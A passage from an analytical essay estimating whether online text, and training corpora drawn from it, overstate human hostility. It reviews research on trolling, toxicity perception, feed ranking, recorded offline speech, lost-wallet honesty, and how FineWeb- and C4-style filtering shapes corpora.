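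| Share of comments that were trolling | Civil comments first | Troll comments first |
|---|---|---|
| After the easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| After the hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

A bad mood and a bad example together almost doubled the rate of trolling. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups, differences in personality can't easily explain the increase. For the rate to rise this much, many participants must have been willing to troll, not just a few.

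The percentages are far too high to represent hostility on the web. The experts counted sarcasm and irrelevant remarks as trolling, including a prediction that Ted Cruz would become president. Participants also had to comment, whereas people with nothing to say usually close the page. Comments in the worst condition averaged 29 words, compared with 44 in the best, which would reduce their weight in a corpus, although that difference could be due to chance.

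Cheng and colleagues then analysed 16.5 million comments on CNN's website, 3.5% of which readers had flagged for breaking the rules. They report that 26% of the flagged comments came from users with no earlier flags, and they take this as a sign that ordinary users are responsible for much of the trolling. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lifelong troll's first flagged comment also counts towards the 26%. The figure means that users with any flagged comments had about four each on average. Better evidence is that, among users with at least ten comments and at least one flag, 40% had a smaller share of their comments flagged than the site as a whole.

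Preceding comments predicted trolling better than the commenter's identity or past record did. The researchers trained models to tell flagged comments from unflagged ones. Given one of each, a model using only whether the previous few comments had been flagged, and whether the same user had written them, would pick out the flagged one 74% of the time. A model using only the user's identity, or only the user's past record, would do so 66% of the time. In discussions of at least five comments, a fifth comment written by a newcomer had a 2% chance of being flagged if none of the first four had been, and a 49% chance if all four had.

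Some of that effect comes from the article's subject, since an article about a mass shooting will provoke more people than one about a new phone. The difference was smaller between threads under the same article, where later comments were flagged 9.6% of the time if the thread's first comment was flagged and 5.9% if it was not. The researchers had excluded banned users from these comparisons, so the most persistent trolls were missing, which probably made personality look less important than it is.

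These results are compatible with those of Mamakos and Finkel. One person may be consistently ruder than another, while the rudeness of any one comment depends mostly on the argument it is part of. Events had a similar effect across Reddit in late May 2020, when the same people became angrier after the murder of George Floyd. In the data on toxic accounts, Kumar and colleagues found that the toxic share of comments rose from 0.7% to 0.9%, while toxic accounts made up almost the same share of active accounts as before, 15.7% compared with 15.4%.

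If trolling spreads from one person to another, a loud minority can do harm beyond its own comments. Suppose one user starts a hundred threads with an insult, and each insult provokes one hostile reply from someone who would otherwise have been polite. Other people then write half of the hostile comments. In the equation, those replies raise D rather than S.

### People who write nothing

All of these figures leave out people who read but never comment, although S also depends on how hostile those people would be if they wrote. Researchers can't measure this from the sites' data, because these readers leave no comments to score.

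In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025), Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen randomly assigned 520 American Reddit users to six private forums and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in the summer of 2024. Each week they surveyed participants, including those who hadn't commented, about what they thought of the discussions. In total, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, an average of about 17 each, and one person wrote 114. The other 189 wrote nothing, some because they had lost interest in the study.

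People who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were more likely to stay silent. But among those who did write, people who found the discussions toxic wrote more. Men and people with a strong interest in politics also wrote more. Oswald and colleagues suggest that unpleasant discussions drive away people who are sensitive to hostility, so that those who remain don't mind it or even enjoy it. S rises if the people who leave are also gentler.

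The experiment doesn't show that they are gentler, though, because some people who dislike insults often use them. The survey answers also came while the discussions were going on, so the heavy writers may have seen more toxicity because they got into more arguments. There was also little toxicity to react to. The average score was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because everyone knew that researchers were watching and most participants were liberals who largely agreed with each other. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*, the war between Israel and Gaza drew the most toxic comments, followed by gender, prostitution and gun control.

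One part of the experiment came close to directly testing whether quiet people write milder comments than the usual writers. In two of the six forums, the researchers paid people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment. This led more of the quiet people to write and spread the writing somewhat more evenly. If quiet people were much milder, the comments in those forums should have become less toxic, but they did not. With so few forums and so little toxicity to begin with, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

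The effect of silent people on S depends on how many there are. If all writers are alike and silent people would be half as hostile as them, S would be about 1.2 with 189 silent people out of 520, as in the experiment, and about 1.8 on a site where nine in ten readers never comment. If silent people would be as hostile as writers, S would be 1 regardless of how many there were.

A reasonable guess for public discussions is therefore an S between about 0.5 and 2, with Wikipedia near the bottom and political arguments on Twitter in the upper half. The upper end relies mostly on the untested idea that people who don't write are less hostile, because the evidence about people who do write seldom requires an S much above 1. The figure of 11 comes from Reddit, where the most active writers are not far more hostile per comment than everyone else, as an S that high would require.

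## Why readers think the web more hostile than it is

Someone who has read a lot of abusive comments may overestimate how hostile the web is, and so conclude that it makes people look more hostile than they are. This error is separate from any distortion in the text itself. Suppose that 2% of the words on a forum are hostile, that its members are just as hostile offline, and that readers think the forum's figure is 10%. The forum represents its members accurately, with a skew ratio of 1, but readers would say that it makes its members look five times as hostile as they are. Many people's belief that web text overstates human hostility probably rests on impressions like these.

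### Guessing how many people are toxic

Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,090 Americans in three studies between June 2023 and April 2024. Most participants read how Kumar and colleagues had defined and measured toxicity, then guessed what percentage of Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment during the 18 months those researchers studied. The average guess was about 41%, while Kumar and colleagues had found 3.1%. In the first survey, people who spent more time on Reddit were no more accurate than the rest.

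Participants understood what counted as toxic. In the second survey, 185 people sorted 20 real Reddit comments, half of which the classifier had rated severely toxic. Their average sensitivity (a d′ of 2.45) means a typical participant would sort about 89% of comments correctly, and they showed almost no bias toward calling comments toxic or harmless. Yet they guessed that 45% of accounts had posted toxic comments, and all but eight participants guessed too high.

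The size of the overestimate depends on the strict cut-off behind the 3.1%. A rough correction of the looser cut-offs suggests the true share is 8% or more, which would make the overestimate about fivefold at most, rather than thirteenfold.

Participants in the first survey were much more accurate about how much the toxic accounts wrote. They guessed 38% of everything on Reddit, and the true figure was 33%. Lee and colleagues suggest that people see about as much toxic content as they expect to, but attribute it to far too many users. The evidence for this is weak, because the 33% includes everything those accounts wrote, and about 97% of it was not toxic. Participants' average guess for the share of accounts that were toxic was also almost the same, at 38%, so many of them may have assumed that toxic accounts write about as much as others and come close to the right answer by luck. Lee and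 colleagues don't report asking what share of comments is toxic (it was 0.8%). Their surveys therefore show that readers overestimate the number of hostile people, but not that they overestimate the amount of hostile text.

People also tend to overestimate small groups of every kind, because when they are unsure of a percentage, they guess closer to the middle of the scale. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this explanation, and the answers to their questions about false news support it. Participants guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when 8.5% had, and that 37% had shared at least ten false articles, when fewer than 0.5% had. The second group was less than a seventeenth the size of the first, but the average guess fell by only about a fifth. Because the guesses changed so little with the true figures, they may have more to do with how people handle percentages than with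 what they think of the web. If the researchers had asked how many people insult others offline, the answers might have been far too high as well.

### What happens when researchers correct the guess

Lee and colleagues used the third survey to test whether correcting this error would improve people's view of others. They randomly assigned 611 people to two groups. One group guessed the Reddit figure and then read two paragraphs that gave the true figure and some related findings, and said that most people never share toxic content online. The other group read about how Reddit was founded.

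People who read the correction felt better afterwards and saw less moral decline in the United States. They were also more likely to realise that other Americans, like themselves, want less harmful content online. But they were no less cynical and no more trusting of people in general, although Lee and colleagues had predicted both changes. The estimated effects were −0.03 for cynicism (standard error 0.09) and −0.02 for trust (standard error 0.12).

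The better mood may come simply from reading good news, since the text about Reddit's founding contained none. The null results are more informative, because if people based their view of human nature largely on how common they thought online trolls were, learning that the figure was 3% rather than 40% should have changed that view. Two paragraphs may be too little to change a lifelong attitude, but people seem able to believe that the web is full of toxic users without applying that belief to everyone they meet.

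### Outrage that writers say they did not feel

Readers can also misjudge a single post. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) describes research led by William Brady. His team used software to find people who had just tweeted about American politics, some with outrage and some without. Within 15 minutes of each tweet, the team asked the writer how outraged and how happy they had felt. Other people then read the tweets and judged the writers' feelings. The studies involved 333 writers and 650 readers, according to Dolan's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023).

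Readers saw more outrage than the writers reported, but they judged happiness more accurately. Readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more. Brady thinks these people see so much outrage from politically active users that they come to expect it from everyone. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the first three studies. He corrected it and still reproduced the reported effects. This is reassuring about the calculations, but it doesn't show whether new readers would make the same mistake.

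The cause of the gap is less clear. Readers may see anger that isn't there, or writers may put on more anger than they feel. Brady told Dolan that exaggeration by writers could not fully explain the result, but that his team had not designed the studies to separate the two. The writers' reports of their own anger may also be too low, because some had a few minutes to calm down, and people who answer a researcher's message may be calmer than those who ignore it.

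It matters which explanation is right because a training corpus contains people's words, not their feelings. If a mildly annoyed woman writes that a tax bill is "an absolute disgrace", the text overstates her anger, and a model learns from the text. If she writes "I don't support this bill" and readers imagine her shouting, the text is accurate and the readers are wrong. Such mistakes could still affect research, because toxicity classifiers learn from readers' judgments. A classifier trained by people who mistake bluntness for hostility would overestimate the hostility in blunt writing. The Dutch students who found their partners less polite in chat may have made this mistake, since coders found no hostile language there.

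Brady's team also tested how such posts affect people's views of a whole group. They built artificial Twitter feeds and varied how many of the tweets were ones whose outrage readers tend to overestimate. People who saw more of these tweets thought the whole network was angrier and disliked its political opponents more, and they considered outraged posts more acceptable. Goldenberg and Willer, in *Amplification of emotion on social media*, point out that emotion can grow when people express it, when others interpret it, and when they judge what the whole group feels. Only the first changes the text directly. But they also argue that people conform to what they think their group feels, so a reader who overestimates the group's anger may later write an angrier post.

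### What ranking adds

Readers' impressions also depend on which posts they see. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the number of posts on X, formerly Twitter, at about 400 million a day. A user reads a few hundred of them, or roughly one in a million. Software chooses most of these by predicting which posts the user will reply to, repost, pause to read or otherwise engage with.

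To measure the effect of Twitter's ranking, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. They found anger, frustration or hostility toward the writer's political opponents in 8.5% of the recent tweets and 11.6% of the ranked ones, according to the supplement to the paper's 2023 preprint.

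Ranking increased the political animosity in the tweets users saw by about a third. It also raised the anger in those tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 in political tweets, but made no significant difference to happiness. Users were less keen to see the political tweets that the ranking chose than the recent ones. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what each user said they wanted to see, animosity fell, but almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

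These percentages probably overstate hostility, since frustration with a senator counts as animosity. If readers see too much outrage in tweets, that would also inflate the percentages, but it should affect the comparison less because the same people rated both sets. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 also rated the tweets, with broadly similar results. The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. An increase of a third is too small by itself to explain why Danes in Bor and Petersen's survey saw strangers insulted more than twice as often online as offline.

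Ranking may also hide kindness. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. The algorithm slightly demoted posts expressing care for others and promoted posts expressing values such as tradition, security and obedience to rules. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible, though they have not tested this experimentally. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and people often reply to posts they object to.

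News from elsewhere also makes the web seem more hostile. Immoral acts that people learn about online provoke more outrage than those they witness in person, according to *Morality in the anthropocene*, probably because the online ones are more extreme. Someone who has seen two fights in his life can watch ten online in a morning, and although those fights are real, they aren't typical of how people around him behave.

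### How likes teach people to express outrage

Ranking changes what people see, and the likes and shares that follow can also change what they write. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018, and the rest about United Airlines, after a passenger was hurt when staff had him forced off an overbooked plane. They trained a classifier to detect moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

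Brady and colleagues found that when the likes and shares for a person's outraged tweets doubled, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The result held up in models that allowed for events on particular days, such as a big news story that could bring more likes on Monday and more anger on Tuesday. The effect is small. A 2.5% increase repeated every day would double a person's outrage in about a month, but the growth probably levels off, because they also found that feedback had less effect the longer someone had been tweeting.

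Two experiments with 240 people provide better evidence of causation. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. After an outraged feed, the odds that they picked the outraged tweet first were about five to one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes on average, and participants chose them increasingly often. In the second, neutral tweets got more likes for half the participants, who learned to choose those instead. Likes therefore seem able to encourage neutral posts as well as outraged ones. But participants were choosing between ready-made tweets and had an incentive to get likes, so they may have learned which tweets got likes without becoming angrier or writing differently outside the laboratory.

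Outrage is also different from hostility. Someone who condemns an airline for injuring a passenger is outraged, but may not want to hurt or demean anyone. But some of the outrage that people learn to express will take the form of insults, which raises D because the same people now write more hostile text online. Ranking contributes indirectly, since it determines how many people see a post and so how many can like it. Milli and colleagues note that the recent tweets in their comparison may already contain more animosity for this reason. If so, the full effect of ranking is larger than a third.

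### What gets into a corpus

A crawl does not repeat a page each time someone reads it. Suppose a site has 10,000 posts, 100 of them hostile, and its software shows each hostile post 5,000 times and each of the others 1,000 times. Hostile posts make up 4.8% of what readers see, but only 1% of what a crawler collects if it copies every post once. A developer who judged the crawled text by scrolling through the site would expect almost five times as much hostility as the crawled text contains.

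Even a crawl that ignores the feed does not represent people in general, because it still leaves out users who don't post. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes an argument by Lisa Oswald and other social scientists that very active users mislead researchers as well as ordinary readers about everyone else.

Popularity can also affect a corpus, regardless of what any one person's feed displays. When a politician's insult becomes famous, news sites quote it and other users repeat it, so a crawler may find it on hundreds of pages. Developers often delete duplicates, but articles about the insult remain.

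The effect is stronger if a developer uses votes to decide what to keep. Suppose 30% of the hostile posts on the site above have enough votes to pass, compared with 10% of the others. The developer keeps 30 hostile posts and 990 others, and the hostile share rises from 1% to 2.9%. If users instead vote hostile posts down and only 2% pass, the share falls to 0.2%. Both changes belong to C, and whether the share rises or falls depends on what the site's users reward.

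Choosing pages by the number of links to them favors the page a link points to rather than the post that contains the link. A thousand furious posts linking to a sober report of a murder trial may bring only the report into the corpus. The report's language is civil, but a corpus chosen this way could contain far more about murder than most people's conversations do.

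## How hostile and how kind people are offline

To say that a corpus overstates hostility, one needs a figure for how hostile people are offline. In the skew ratio this figure is h, the share of the average person's offline talk that is hostile, and halving the estimate of h doubles the ratio. Much of the research on offline conduct measures something else, such as how often people help a neighbour or keep a lost wallet. Those results may be better evidence of human character than h is, but measuring h requires recordings of what people say.

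### Recordings of everyday talk

Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, had 186 adults wear a small recorder over one or two weekends. It recorded for 30 or 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes, which produced about 19,000 clips with audible speech. Three coders then marked which of 14 kinds of behaviour the wearer showed in each clip.

| Behaviour | Average share of a person's clips | Agreement between coders (1 = perfect) |
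|---|---|---|
| Offering help or support | 16.2% | 0.51 |
| Complaining | 7.8% | 0.74 |
| Showing sympathy or concern | 6.1% | 0.69 |
| Criticising | 4.6% | 0.78 |
| Showing affection | 4.2% | 0.95 |
| Praising | 3.8% | 0.67 |
| Thanking | 3.2% | 0.93 |
| Apologising | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| Blaming | 0.8% | 0.49 |
| Being sarcastic | 0.6% | 0.39 |
| Being condescending | 0.6% | 0.38 |

These figures are averages over people, as h requires. Help, sympathy, affection, praise, thanks and apologies together came up more than five times as often as criticism, blame, sarcasm and condescension. If complaints count as unkind too, the ratio falls to about 2.5.

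Much of the unkindness was too mild to call hostile. In one example of criticism, someone tells another person to get off their butt and make lunch, which a tired parent might say without wanting to hurt anyone. But the example of condescension includes a slur about someone's intelligence. The share of clips with real hostility is therefore probably between 0.6%, the share with condescension, and 4.6%, the share with criticism. People also varied widely. One woman criticised others in 22% of her clips, while ten people never did.

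The sample was unusual. It included 52 women with breast cancer and their partners, who offered help in 20.6% of their clips, compared with 11.9% for the 73 healthy adults in a meditation trial. The cancer group also criticised slightly more often, in 5.1% of clips against 4.0%. The weekend recordings left out most of working life, and all the participants knew about the recorder, although nobody had told them that the coders would look for moral behaviour.

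Telephone calls provide a second estimate. In *DeToxy*, Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues (2021) looked for toxic speech in several collections of recordings, including Switchboard, which consists of phone conversations between American strangers. They defined toxicity much as Perspective's makers do. Three annotators used both the audio and the transcripts, and labeled each utterance by majority vote. In Switchboard, 456 of 259,890 utterances were toxic, or 0.18%. The average utterance lasted 3.6 seconds.

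The rate of toxicity in these phone calls is probably lower than in most family conversations at home, because strangers who have agreed to a recorded chat on a set topic have little reason to insult each other. The same annotation found much higher rates in performed speech: 1.0% of utterances from the sitcom *Friends*, 0.9% of those from podcasts, and 2.7% of those from actors performing emotional scenes. Drama depends on conflict, so anyone who learned about people mainly from scripts would expect far more hostility than the phone calls contain.

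Counting utterances puts the clips and the calls on roughly the same scale. If the wearer talks for about 20 seconds of a clip, the clip holds five or six utterances of Switchboard's length. If each condescending or critical clip contains just one such remark, about 0.1% of utterances are condescending and 0.9% are critical, and Switchboard's 0.18% falls between the two. A reasonable guess for h is therefore about 2 hostile words per 1,000, but anything from 1 to 9 is possible, which could change a skew ratio by a factor of nine.

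### Scoring speech with tools built for text

A seemingly simpler method is to transcribe many conversations and run them through the same classifier that researchers use on web comments. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025) did this for political podcasts, using the Perspective classifier. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, also labelled as toxic 86% of the examined segments with Perspective scores above 0.7. But podcast hosts are performing for an audience, often about subjects that make people angry, so their toxicity is weak evidence of how people talk at home.

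Casual talk is harder to score. Ghosh and colleagues ran a text classifier over Switchboard and kept the collection because the classifier flagged at least 10% of its utterances as toxic. Annotators then listened to the utterances and found toxicity in 0.18%. An estimate of h based on that classifier would have been far too high, and a corpus compared with it would have looked milder than human conversation.

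Part of the problem is that such classifiers learn from writing. Ghosh and colleagues trained one classifier on online comments and another on transcribed speech. Even on speech transcripts typed by people, the first scored 0.80 and the second 0.93, where 1 is perfect. On harmless utterances that contained a word common in hate speech, the first scored about half as well as the second.

Swearing is a likely source of false alarms when software scores conversations for toxicity. *The Utility and Ubiquity of Taboo Words* reports that swearing is common in public conversation and that ten words account for 80% of it. Kumar and colleagues surveyed readers about social media comments and examined ones that Perspective had scored as toxic but readers had not. Profanity explained 82% of these, including a mild complaint about "damn cultural colloquialisms". Two friends swearing cheerfully could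 easily get a higher score than a couple arguing bitterly without swearing.

Transcripts can also understate hostility, because they leave out tone. A transcript of "Well done" doesn't show whether the speaker was proud or contemptuous. Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, assembled 32,561 audio clips, about half of them toxic in a broad sense that includes sarcasm and sexual or frightening speech. In 41% of the toxic clips, the words were harmless and only the voice was toxic. They generated many of the clips artificially to have this property, so the figure doesn't show how common it is in natural speech.

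People can convey contempt through tone of voice in person, but in writing they have to put it into words. A woman who would answer her brother with a chilly "fine" in person may type "you always do this, you selfish idiot". She may be no angrier online, but a count of hostile words would go from zero to several. Some of what looks like online disinhibition in text could therefore be hostility that people would have expressed in person through their tone.

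### Small requests at home

Kindness is easier to observe than hostility because it happens more often. For *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (2023), Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues filmed 363 people in everyday settings, speaking eight languages in places including Italy, Laos, Ghana, Ecuador and northern Australia. They looked for moments when one adult signalled a need for immediate help, for instance by asking for a knife or visibly struggling to reach a light switch. They found 1,100 such moments in 41 hours of video, about one every 2.3 minutes. These moments were most frequent when people were cooking or doing housework together and much rarer when people were just talking.

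People complied with 752 (79%) of the 950 requests that ended in a clear response, refused 90 (9%) and ignored 108 (11%). Relatives were no more helpful than friends and neighbours. Murrinhpatha speakers in Australia ignored requests more often than average, but they too usually complied. *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* (Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in children, although how they help differs between cultures.

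Even the refusals were mostly polite. In 63% of them, the person only gave a reason, such as being busy, and in just 7% they said only "no". But these were small favors between people who knew each other, so they are weak evidence of how people treat strangers, or of whether they would give up a week's wages to help a relative.

The films also show how text can make people look less helpful than they are, even when nobody is hostile. In most of the languages, people usually helped without saying anything but nearly always spoke when they refused. If 30% of those who helped also spoke, a transcript would contain about 226 spoken acceptances and 88 spoken refusals. Refusals would make up 28% of the spoken answers, although people refused only 11% of the requests they didn't ignore.

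### Lost wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested how people treat strangers when they have something to gain. Their assistants walked into banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries, handed an employee a wallet they said they had found in the street, and left. Each of the 17,303 wallets was transparent and contained a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45.

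Employees contacted the owner for 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose from 46% for wallets without money to 72% for these. Concern for the owner explains part of this, because a key is useful only to its owner, and employees reported 9 percentage points fewer wallets when the key was missing. People also told the researchers that keeping a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing. National rates ranged from 14% to 76%, so a single figure for human honesty would hide large differences between countries.

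People often underestimate this honesty. According to the World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* (2025), residents of Toronto put the chance of getting a lost wallet back from a stranger at 23%, but more than 80% of wallets came back in an experiment there. People returned two thirds of 200 wallets dropped in 20 North American cities, about double what Americans expected. *Caring and sharing* also puts the actual rate in the 40 countries at 1.8 times the expected one, and concludes that people are far too pessimistic about each other.

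The last comparison is the weakest. The survey asked about a stranger finding the wallet, whereas Cohn and colleagues gave theirs to employees at a front desk. As Scientific American pointed out, their experiment doesn't show what passers-by would have done. Cohn and colleagues also described the experiment itself to 299 people and offered them a bonus for accurate predictions. These people predicted that Americans would report 73% of the empty wallets, far more than the 46% in the three countries, and 55% of the fullest, which was too low. They were too optimistic about the effort people will make over a worthless wallet and too pessimistic about how honest people are with a valuable one.

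### Good and bad deeds in an ordinary day

Recordings and wallets cover a few kinds of behaviour. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues covered more in *Morality in everyday life* (2014). They messaged 1,252 American and Canadian adults on their phones five times a day for three days, asking whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral in the past hour. Of 13,240 reports, 15.3% described something moral and 13.6% something immoral.

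That near balance hides a large difference between what people experience and what they hear about. People reported doing good more often than doing wrong, perhaps out of vanity, but they also reported being treated well more often than badly, which vanity doesn't explain well. Yet they heard about immoral acts, through gossip and other second-hand sources, more than twice as often as moral ones.

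Web text is mostly people telling others about things, so it probably resembles the second-hand reports more than the first-hand ones. The web text used to train a model could then describe more wrongdoing than most people encounter in their own lives, even if the writing itself were perfectly civil.

The 13.6% covers more than hostility. Participants decided for themselves what was immoral, and their answers included lying, unfairness and a lack of self-discipline. For example, someone who felt guilty about skipping the gym could have counted that.

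### Cruelty that nobody records

These methods all detect kindness better than cruelty. In a family that lets researchers film its dinners, the father probably doesn't hit people, and if he does, he is likely to wait until the camera is gone. An audio recording can't show a shove. Hofmann and colleagues found no link between where an act took place and whether it was moral, but that finding depends on people reporting their own misdeeds on their phones. The low rates of hostility in recorded talk therefore probably understate hostility in offline life as a whole.

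People who beat or terrorise a partner also seldom write about it. Most accounts of it come from victims, police officers, courts and journalists, and a calm witness statement about years of abuse would get a low toxicity score. In this respect, web text may understate how cruel people are.

Researchers usually measure partner violence by asking people in confidence whether it has happened to them, either ever or in the past year. Surveys of rudeness at work or in the street often do the same. The answers give the share of people affected, which can be high even when the share of hostile words is tiny. Suppose 1,000 people each speak 5 million words a year, and 100 of them hit their partners and also speak 1,000 words of threats each. One person in ten is violent, but the threats make up only 0.002% of the group's words and would raise h from 0.2% to 0.202%. h is therefore a very poor measure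 of how safe these people's homes are.

### Indifference

Most unkindness may be a failure to help rather than hostility or violence. Employees didn't contact the owners of 60% of the empty wallets, and those owners would never have known. The World Happiness Report also describes tests in 24 American cities of whether people help strangers, for example by picking up papers someone has dropped. People helped 53% of the time in 1994 and 49% in 2005.

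Text can make people look more or less caring than they are, depending on which acts require words. In the wallet experiment, honest employees had to write an email and the others wrote nothing, so a model trained on those emails would predict that everyone returns wallets. The home videos had the opposite bias, because people mostly helped without speaking. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

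Some indifference leaves a trace in web text, but a faint one. An unanswered plea for help stays on a forum for years, and people who feel ignored often complain about it. A complaint that nobody stopped to help comes from one person, though, and the hundred who walked by write nothing about it. An unanswered post also doesn't show whether ten people read it or ten thousand.

A corpus could overstate both how much people hate each other and how much they care about each other. Toxicity scores can't detect the second error, and a developer who removed every insult would not make the corpus more accurate about how often people fail to help. The second error would worry Soares more, because he expects an AI to kill people out of indifference rather than hatred.

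### Which figures can stand beside a rate per comment

The rates for wallets, requests and moral events aren't shares of comments, so it makes no sense to compare them with the share of Reddit comments that are toxic. They need separate online counterparts. For example, the share of help forum questions that get a useful answer would be a fair match for the share of household requests that people grant. People's reports of how often they are hostile in offline political discussions can't be compared with the Reddit figure either, because they give a frequency rather than a share of what was said.

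The recorded clips and phone calls come much closer, but the length of the unit still matters. About 0.8% of comments on Wikipedia's talk pages were personal attacks, while 0.18% of Switchboard utterances were toxic, a ratio of about 4.6. But a 3.6-second utterance is about nine words long, so a 36-word comment has four times as many chances to include something nasty. If toxic utterances are scattered at random through the phone calls, 0.7% of four-utterance passages contain at least one, which lowers the ratio to 1.1. If they come in bursts, as they would in a quarrel, the ratio is between 1.1 and 4.6.

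The definitions also differ. A personal attack is a narrower category than a rude remark, so counting all the rudeness on Wikipedia would push the ratio back up. The callers were also strangers taking care to be polite. These two figures can therefore support either the claim that the web is as mild as conversation or the claim that it is several times as hostile.

Nobody seems to have properly measured hostility in both speech and online writing. A study could have people wear recorders for several weeks and hand over everything they wrote online in that time, including private messages. The researchers would cut the speech and writing into passages of equal length, remove the "ums" and emoji that reveal the source, and have the same readers rate all the passages. Other raters would listen to the audio to measure how much hostility was lost in the transcripts. Averaging over people would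 give h and D on one scale, and weighting by how much each person wrote would give S.

Such a study would need about 12,000 passages from each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4%, and more because passages from the same person tend to be alike. Bollich and colleagues collected and coded about 19,000 clips from 186 people, so at least the offline half is feasible.

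## How much hostile text reaches a training corpus

A language model can learn from a hostile comment under a news article, such as "You are a liar and everyone here knows it," only if moderators leave it up, a crawler copies it and the developer's cleaning software keeps it. These stages determine C, the factor that links the hostile share of everything people write online to the hostile share of a corpus. They also remove a great deal of harmless text, so C could be above or below 1.

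The leading AI companies say little about their training text, so the best evidence comes from English corpora that researchers have published. The best known are C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma, which all draw mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2007. C4 uses the archive's April 2019 snapshot, and FineWeb uses 96 snapshots. DCLM comes from a research project that compares ways of choosing training text. Dolma combines Common Crawl with code, scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and Reddit.

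### What a crawler can copy

A crawler copies a page as it stands when it visits, so the amount of hostile text it collects depends partly on how quickly moderators delete it. If the crawler visits once a month at a random time, it has about a 1-in-30 chance of copying a comment that a moderator deletes after one day.

Comments that stay up can enter a corpus more than once. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) report in *The FineWeb Datasets* that they first deleted duplicates across all 96 snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens. Deleting them only within each snapshot left 20 trillion, and they chose this method because models trained on the result did better on tests. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear in FineWeb many times, while a comment that moderators soon delete will rarely appear more than once.

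Common Crawl's crawler doesn't log in, so private messages, closed groups and members-only forums stay out of the archive. It also misses many comments on public pages, because some sites load comments with a script after the page opens, and the archive contains only the code the site sends first.

Websites can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. *Going over FineWeb with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports that the New York Times does this to keep out both Common Crawl and OpenAI. Knustad and Johansson found that comments at the New York Times were less often toxic than those at the Washington Post, so a corpus without the Times may be missing some of the web's politer comments.

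In 2024 Reddit agreed to license its posts to Google and OpenAI, and it began to block crawlers whose owners had no agreement with it. Other developers have to rely on older copies. Dolma's Reddit posts, for example, end in March 2023. A company with an agreement can get whole threads, including the short insults that Dolma leaves out. It can also filter them however it likes, and outsiders don't know what it keeps.

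These deals could noticeably change the share of comments in a corpus. Kumar and colleagues' Reddit data contained 2.2 billion comments from 18 months. At 50 tokens each, they would total 110 billion tokens, equal to 0.7% of FineWeb's 15 trillion. Ten years of comments at that pace would equal about 5%.

### What the cleaning rules remove

Cleaning removes most of what a crawler collects. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that, among Common Crawl pages that pass a language check, 33.2% survive FineWeb's cleaning and 46.8% survive C4's. But most of the rules filter pages by their form, regardless of how hostile the text is.

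FineWeb and DCLM both reuse rules from an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes blocking 4.6 million web domains and scoring each web address by the words in it. Penedo and colleagues used a blocklist of this kind to remove adult sites. Such a blocklist would not affect a hostile comment on an ordinary news site.

Software then separates the main text of each page from its menus and other clutter. Trafilatura did this for FineWeb, and Resiliparse did it for DCLM. Such programs may treat the readers' comments under an article as clutter and remove them all, hostile and polite alike. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. On a forum page, the comments are the main text, so the software is more likely to keep them.

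C4's makers deleted lines that did not end in a punctuation mark or had fewer than three words, then deleted pages with fewer than five sentences. The line rules would delete "lol ur an idiot" but keep "You are an idiot." Penedo and colleagues rejected the punctuation rule for FineWeb because it removed about 30% of all tokens. They instead removed pages where no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation, or where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. These filters could remove a thread of one-line birthday wishes as well as a thread of one-line insults.

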